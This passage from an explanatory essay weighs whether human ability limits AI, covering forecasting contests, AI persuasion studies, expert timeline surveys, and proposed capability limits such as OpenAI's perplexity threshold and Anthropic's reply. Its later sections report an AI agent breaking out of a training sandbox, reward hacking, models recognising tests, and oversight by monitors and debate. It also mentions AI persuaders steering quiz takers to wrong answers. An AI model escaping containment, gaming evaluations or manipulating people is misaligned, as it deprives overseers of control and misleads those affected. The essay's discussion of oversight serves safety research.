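Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction still holds as of December 2026, since no bot has shown a meaningful lead over a trained human team. But the bots were about 20 points behind in mid-2025, and the prediction will fail if they improve by even a fraction of what they have gained since then. The contests also mix questions about elections and wars with questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver, so they are an imperfect test of geopolitical forecasting.

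### A human-level plateau or noise

If AI forecasting stops improving at about the level of the best people, the remaining error may be noise, in which case people have reached the limit too. Or AI may have learned to forecast as people do, including their mistakes, and a different method could go further. Performance would level off in either case, so the plateau alone would not show which explanation is right.

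Combining forecasts helps show whether forecasters have reached the limit of what is predictable or are making avoidable mistakes. Averaging can cancel mistakes that forecasters make independently, but not noise in the world, so if a team does better than its best member, that member was not at the limit. In spring the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The difference is uncertain but suggests that the best bot was making avoidable mistakes. The same test would work on a team of bots and professionals. If the team clearly beat both groups, neither would be at the limit. Otherwise, they might have reached the limit or might share the same mistakes.

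Another method uses a world that researchers can replay. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes work at the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load the same saved game many times and count how often each outcome occurs. This gives them a close estimate of the true probability, and so of *p*(1 − *p*), the part of the Brier score that no forecaster can remove. Real politics may contain a different amount of noise, but the game could show whether people and machines tend to fall short of the best possible score.

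The strongest evidence that forecasting is near its limit is a 2010 study of American football and box office revenue, co-written by the computer scientist Daniel Reeves. It found that prediction markets were only 3% to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, for example by limiting what teams can spend on players. On Metaculus, professional forecasters improve on a simple baseline by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the gain the markets made in sport. Samotsvety, a team of elite forecasters, appears to do better than ordinary professionals, though the figures are partly self-reported.

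The essay then makes three rough guesses at how good forecasting could get, assuming that AI will improve on people about as much as earlier advances improved on what came before. If a good market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the guess. These guesses involve a lot of improvised arithmetic, but they are more useful than asking whether perfect forecasting is possible, because even a gain of four percentage points could matter.

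### What a small edge is worth

Suppose a bettor can repeatedly find markets priced at 50% where the true chance is 54%. Staking 8% of their money on each bet gives the fastest long-run growth. The money then typically grows by only about 0.3% per bet, but about 25-fold over 1,000 independent bets.

Mispriced bets in real markets don't last long, because traders remove them by exploiting them. A better forecaster can therefore compound gains only while enough of these bets remain. Astral Codex Ten describes a company founder whose AI reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and others were now competing for the rest.

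Machines can also be useful without being more accurate than people. In the same essay, an AI from the company FutureSearch estimated a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes, for $8. A human superforecaster put the chance at 5% to 10%. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so few people consult one.

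Good forecasts improve decisions only if they cover the effects of each choice. For example, a government may want to know how crime would change if it cut police funding. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts think it still trails the best people. Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead. If a bad economy causes a government to lose an election and then continues under its successor, the forecast would link the new government with a bad economy that it didn't cause.

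### Persuading people to change their minds

Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and point out how hard it is to talk a dog into giving up a bone. But people, unlike dogs, respond to arguments, and researchers have measured how persuasive AI's arguments are.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of a control group. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a particular strategy raised it by up to 27%. The most successful strategy was making many factual claims, but the methods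 that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Larger models had a smaller advantage, about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 24 models and about 26,000 people, found sharply diminishing returns to model size for single written messages. Most of the larger models' advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, and leading models' messages almost always were. This looks like a ceiling on how persuasive short messages can be, but conversations leave more room for improvement because a model can answer each person's objections.

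Those experiments mainly compared models with one another. Bengio and colleagues conclude that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where there was a difference. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage.

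None of these results tests Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction, because people risk nothing by moving a slider on a survey. Someone whose support for a tax rises from 40 to 50 may still vote as before. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), comes closer to testing it. In the experiment, 1,242 people took part in a quiz with money at stake, and a persuader tried to steer quiz takers towards a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers followed the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 7.6 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, who earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers earned less when the model argued for wrong answers.

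Those people did act against their own interests, but only because they believed a false claim about a quiz question, and they lost very little. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, while the prediction is about trained persuaders. A proper test would compare AI with experienced salespeople or fraudsters on decisions where people could lose something they value, but this would be hard to do ethically. The second prediction is therefore weaker than it was in early 2025 but not refuted. The models in these trials are well behind those of late 2026.

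Even a small effect on each person could matter across many people. If one conversation in a hundred changed a vote, ten million conversations would change 100,000 votes. It would be hard to get people to have these conversations, though, since the participants in these trials were paid to keep talking.

### Waiting for experiments

Some delays don't depend on how well anyone thinks. Engineers usually test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it, and researchers running a clinical trial have to wait for patients to get better or worse. If a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack over five years from 10% to 8%, a trial needs about 3,200 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, and it takes five years however quickly a computer can analyse the data.

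A better researcher could still save a lot of time by choosing more effective drugs to test. If a drug cut the risk to 5%, the trial would need only about 430 people in each group. The researcher might also find a blood test that shows the benefit within months, although someone would first have to show that the test predicts heart attacks.

Running trials in parallel helps too. If one candidate drug in ten works and each trial takes five years, testing them one after another takes 50 years on average to find a success. Testing 20 at once gives an 88% chance of at least one success within five years. If better judgement raised the success rate to three in ten, six trials would give the same chance. Intelligence and parallel work can therefore greatly shorten a search, but not below the length of one trial, and a treatment that needs several trials in sequence takes longer still. A treatment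 for ageing, which Genewein and colleagues think even an ASI might fail to find, would be among the slowest to test because people age over decades.

After the trials, a product still needs approval, manufacturing and a public willing to use it. FutureSearch's AI cited these hurdles, along with the biology of more than 200 viruses, as reasons for its low forecast about colds. A more intelligent scientist might solve the biology, but people would still have to be willing to use a nasal spray regularly to avoid a mild illness.

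## Surveys and forecasts of AI beyond human level

No one can yet test what might follow human-level AI, so forecasts have to rely partly on informed opinion. Most surveys cover only when experts expect AI to match people. Since 2016, AI Impacts has also asked experts what they expect to happen afterwards.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the best documented of these surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and offered each $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied. Each person received only some of the questions, so many results come from a few hundred answers.

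The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The definition doesn't specify whether the workers are typical or the best in their field. But a machine that met it would outperform ordinary workers at every task, so these researchers evidently didn't see ordinary human ability as a ceiling.

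Grace and colleagues then asked each respondent to assume that HLMI exists and answer one of three questions about what would follow. Two of the questions called for probabilities, and the median answers hardly changed between surveys.

| Event after HLMI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
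| Dramatically faster technological progress (tenfold, for example) within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The third question was whether an argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In that argument, AI takes over nearly all research, and within five years technological progress becomes more than ten times faster. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument likely to be right, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it unlikely.

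The typical researcher therefore expected AI to move far ahead of people eventually, but not suddenly. The combined forecast for HLMI and the median view of what follows it, if treated as independent, imply at least a 30% chance (50% × 60%) that AI will be vastly better than humans by 2077.

The full wording makes that figure harder to interpret. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses "vastly better" to mean "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine that did every job slightly better than people at a thousandth of the cost would count. The other 40 percentage points don't measure belief in a ceiling either. Machines have to be vastly better at every profession, so a respondent might expect a ban, a shortage of money or a single profession where they fall short.

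### How wording changes the answers

Grace and colleagues asked another group about the "full automation of labor", when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than for every *task*. But occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Respondents who were asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last that could be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not. They may also have pictured employers replacing workers, although they were told to consider only whether machines could do the work.

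Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of HLMI by particular years, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 34 years.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the headline dates also depend on the method of analysis. Each person supplies only three points, so analysts have to fit a curve through them and then combine the curves. If three people are certain that AI will arrive in 10, 20 and 100 years respectively, averaging their curves puts the 50% point at 20 years, while averaging their dates gives 43. The 2116 date is especially sensitive to the method. It was 93 years away, and the questions that named particular years usually went no further than 50 years ahead, so part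 of the forecast comes from the shape of the fitted curve.

Surveys also use the same term for different levels of ability. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than beating workers at every task, so a later date in a survey that uses the stricter definition doesn't necessarily mean that opinion has changed.

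People who disagree about how likely something is can still agree that it is possible. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "a real risk" that AI abilities will rapidly outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Someone could sign it whether they put that risk at 5% or 95%.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people. TechSpot reports that 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report's researchers thought that existing systems planned poorly over long periods, could not learn continuously and lacked a structured memory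 of past events.

These are doubts about a method, and a different design might supply what it is said to lack. LeCun, who doubts current methods but not the goal, could answer "very unlikely" without believing in a human ceiling. It is also unclear whether the systems of late 2026 count as scaled-up versions of the approaches of early 2025, because developers have changed their training methods as well as adding compute.

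### Expectations in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026.

For this round, AGI meant a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

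The 2050 date is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two answers gives only a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. The date is also for when panellists will agree that AGI has arrived, so forecasters who expect a dispute should choose a later date than the one they expect for the technology. A footnote to the results defines AGI differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much closer to ASI than the 90th-percentile threshold is.

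Another LEAP question used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI's effect by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. These answers are forecasts of AI's effect on society, not of its intelligence. Cheap AI that was only as good as a competent professional could transform the economy, and a far more intelligent system might have little effect if few people used it.

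Experts' average on this scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of LEAP's early forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent. About half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

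Other groups expect a much shorter gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards (*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). They answered nearly three years after the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, and "AGI-like" is a looser standard than HLMI, so their profession may not explain the difference. AI researchers also still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers.

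The boldest recent forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), whose group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. The group changed its forecast after METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was contributing to the work. Such a system would surpass people only in AI research, but Good's argument depends on that field.

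### How earlier forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

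| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
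| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | about $65 billion |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests. He blames part of his error on treating progress as a straight line. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two more points every six months gives a forecast of 8% a year later, while continued doubling gives 16%.

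The largest miss was in mathematics. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that when AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median forecast was about 2054. In November 2026, working with Claude, Alpöge found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

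Researchers also got the order wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal in 22, but AI proved such theorems first. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers to name an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over, the largest group of answers (91) named computing and mathematical jobs. Those occupations still exist, but the answers suggest that researchers expected work that is hard for people to be hard for machines too.

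Todd's comparison probably makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. Many of his measures depend on the same underlying progress, so one surprise can count as several mistakes. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a different set of forecasts, which predicted the scores on several tests well. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear failure was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

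Forecasters have also expected progress too soon. In 1965 I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. Recent underestimates are a good reason to expect AI milestones earlier than surveys suggest, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to surpass people by a larger margin, because scores on tests such as FrontierMath cannot exceed 100% and revenue depends on customers as well as ability.

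### Who answers, and who has an interest

People who find superintelligence interesting may be more willing to answer questions about it. AI Impacts found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part in the 2023 survey as the average person contacted. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. This reduces the concern about differences such as seniority, but nobody can compare the opinions of respondents with those of people who never replied. If 29% of respondents find the explosion argument likely and 85% of those invited did not reply, the share of everyone invited who find it likely could be from 4% to 89%.

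Employees of AI companies know about unreleased models, but they also gain if investors expect those models to be powerful. According to one comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies are within easy reach of AI that outperforms the most capable humans by nearly any measure of intelligence. Academics can have interests too, since a researcher working on an alternative to language models benefits if people doubt that scaling will work. About two-thirds of the AAAI respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to Teun van der Weij. An interest doesn't make a forecast wrong. Company leaders had some of the strongest reasons to exaggerate, but their forecasts were only slightly off in Todd's comparison.

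Repeated surveys are good for tracking how informed opinion varies and changes over time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows named forecasters and shows that only Todd moved his date for AGI earlier during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. If forecasters were using all the evidence they had, the direction of their next change should be unpredictable, so swings like these may mean that they overreact to recent news or copy one another.

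Surveys could measure belief in a human ceiling directly by having researchers say whether any method, given unlimited time, could produce a machine that outperforms the best person in every field. Most existing questions set a deadline or specify a method, so a "no" could reflect belief in a ceiling or only doubt about the deadline or method. Even a unanimous answer would show only what researchers believe.

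## Proposals to measure and limit how far AI exceeds people

Whether human ability is a ceiling also matters for safety. People can still check much of what AI does, because an engineer who understands a design can find its flaws. If AI keeps improving after it passes the best engineers, they will have to supervise work that none of them can fully check. A serious mistake or deliberate deception, for example in the software that controls a power grid, could then go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe. In the worst case, AI systems could pursue aims that nobody chose, and people could lose the ability to stop them. AI that stopped at the level of the best experts could still do great harm, since it could run as millions of copies, but human experts could follow its reasoning.

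In DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, Shah and colleagues assumed that human ability is not a ceiling for AI and concluded that safety methods must use AI's help and keep pace with the systems they supervise. For example, suppose an AI system produces 10,000 pieces of work a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a second system flags 90% of the harmful pieces and 1% of the harmless ones. People then have to check about 109 pieces a day, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones. If they checked 109 pieces at random each day, they would find a harmful one about once every nine days.

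The reviewers still have to recognise a harmful piece of work. One method that might help is debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether the work is safe, each tries to expose the other's errors, and a human judge decides which is right. Following an argument about a flaw is often easier than finding the flaw. The method fails if the correct argument is too hard for the judge to follow, or if both systems miss the same problem.

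### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limiting AI's lead over people directly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they set out two principles:

1. AI companies should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow.
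2. Before a company passes each threshold, it should have to show that it has adequate safeguards.

Altman and Brockman want to limit AI's abilities because they think aligning it with human aims may not be enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

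Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman give no number for this threshold and no timetable, and they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for common limits a week earlier, also without saying when the first should take effect.

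Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This describes the text fairly, since a company could satisfy both principles with a very lenient threshold. OpenAI has paused training once, however. Constantin reports that an AI agent broke out of a sandbox, a closed training environment, and that in September the company suspended both training and tests of its strongest models. Altman and Brockman say this had "a real competitive cost" and argue that cautious companies will fall behind unless everyone follows the same rules.

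### How perplexity works

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next word. If it gave the words that actually came next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Suppose the model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would score 1.

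Prediction is closely related to compression. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, an ideal code based on those probabilities stores them in 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits per word, which gives a perplexity of 2² = 4. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor, or compressor, on a very large amount of text. He therefore regards better prediction as the key to understanding progress in AI.

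OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, the model that did new mathematics gave it 47%, and a model in the expected range would give it about 50%. A very large difference in what models can do may therefore appear as a small difference in prediction.

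Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the faster rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four months.

Part of the acceleration may come from the test, which uses a small sample of OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Newer models also train more on code than older ones did.

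### Why the scale has no human mark

Altman and Brockman want to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, but perplexity does not compare AI with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure AI passed people years ago, when it was still far worse than them at most useful work.

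Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Regulators therefore couldn't work out in advance which value is dangerous, and would have to base a limit on experience of what models can do at each level. They could still set a threshold slightly below the best current model's perplexity and examine the next model carefully.

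Comparing companies' models is also difficult, because perplexity scores depend on the test text and on how a model divides words into tokens. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/8. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 8. If the word is three tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, although the prediction is equally good. Analysts can correct for tokenization by measuring performance per character, but they cannot correct for differences in private test data.

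### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He uses the term pretraining loss because developers measure it after a model has learned to predict text and before reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

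The first problem is that loss doesn't measure any of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. The ability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
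| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' loss figures are not comparable because each company uses its own data and units. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to show the minimum a model can do but not the maximum.

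Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much such a cap would slow progress, using data from 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 ECI points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Under a cap, progress would therefore continue at about 52% of its normal speed, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The real slowdown could be smaller, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other improvements. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading private models.

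Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily inflate a model's loss. For instance, a developer could change the last stage of pretraining in a way that raises loss but leaves the product equally good. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it gives some real words a probability of zero. Making a model look worse on tests of finished abilities is harder, because the company has to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

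The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models, which may be less safe. A badly designed reward can train a model to maximise the reward instead of doing what its designers wanted. Anthropic compared four recent models in an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and scores fell as model size increased, reaching 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may explain its better score.

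Larger pretrained models have their own safety problem. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring AI systems to improve too. Because there is so little evidence, limiting what the finished model can do makes more sense than limiting one stage of its training.

A limit on training compute would have the same weakness. Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold for strict safety duties under laws in California and New York. The Colossus 2 data centre could perform that many in two days at a fifth of its peak rate. Better algorithms have made the number of operations a poor guide to a model's ability.

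Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: the finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside each company would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks AI's share of the work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as performance scores. These measures track whether people can still oversee AI, but not how far it is ahead of them. Tracking oversight may be more useful in a safety rule.

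### Grading work above human level

Finished models are hard to test because people struggle to grade work that is better than their own, which DeepMind researchers call the evaluation problem. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model more accurate than the examiners would lose marks for correct answers, and its score couldn't go much above 93% unless it repeated their errors.

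Harder exams only postpone the problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Even a valid exam may not show how large a lead is. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that tests can rank models but can't establish how many times better one is than another. One extra point might reflect a trivial improvement or the ability to make scientific discoveries.

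Some work has a check that doesn't depend on a person understanding it:

- **Proofs.** Several proof checkers accepted Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody had to read it line by line. People still have to state the right theorem, and nobody knows how to state "this policy is fair" as one.
- **Contests between systems.** Elo ratings continue well above the best human player. They need a clear rule for who has won, though, and an average rating can hide a weakness like the one amateurs exploited in KataGo.
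- **Predictions of later events.** The outcome settles who was right, however obscure the reasoning. But chance obscures small leads, and a prediction about 2040 is of little use to someone deciding whether to release a model next month.

These checks cover much of mathematics, software and forecasting. They work badly for long-term plans whose harm would appear only after people had carried them out, which is where supervisors most need help.

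### A prohibition and a limit on growth

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is stricter than OpenAI's proposal. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. OpenAI's proposal would let a company that has shown adequate safeguards proceed without asking the public, although Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed people.

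A ban also depends on the definition of superintelligence. The statement concerns AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Read literally, it would permit a system that was far better than anyone at AI research but poor at diplomacy. If Good's argument is right, such a system could be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Nobody can test a system on "essentially all" tasks before building it, so a regulator would need an earlier warning sign. Perplexity might serve as one despite its faults.

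A third approach is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer. It would let the government require such limits and place its own evaluators inside AI companies. The limits would not cap how capable AI eventually becomes, so it could still far surpass people, but researchers would have more time to develop safeguards.

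Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models kept falling at its 2026 rate, it would drop by about 0.23 in that time, as much as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Objections to limits

Limits on AI would delay its benefits as well as its dangers. Altman and Brockman themselves call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and mention treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks as benefits. Limits would also restrain only the companies that obey them. If a rival or a foreign government kept going, the most cautious developers would lose influence over the most capable systems.

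A pause may also achieve less than it appears to. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies could spend a pause in pretraining looking for better ways to train models. Models' abilities might then jump when pretraining resumed, and supervisors would have to deal with a larger change at once. Limits on using new models for AI research could reduce this risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a leading model before using it for such research.

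Others doubt that superintelligence is close enough to need a limit. Newport calls it a fairy tale. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that extrapolations from test scores overstate the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. If he is right, a limit set well above today's systems would do little to hold companies back, because none would reach it soon.

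People can lose the ability to check AI's work long before AI surpasses them at everything. Claude has already helped produce a proof too long for anyone to read, while OpenAI's agents still fail at much ordinary research.
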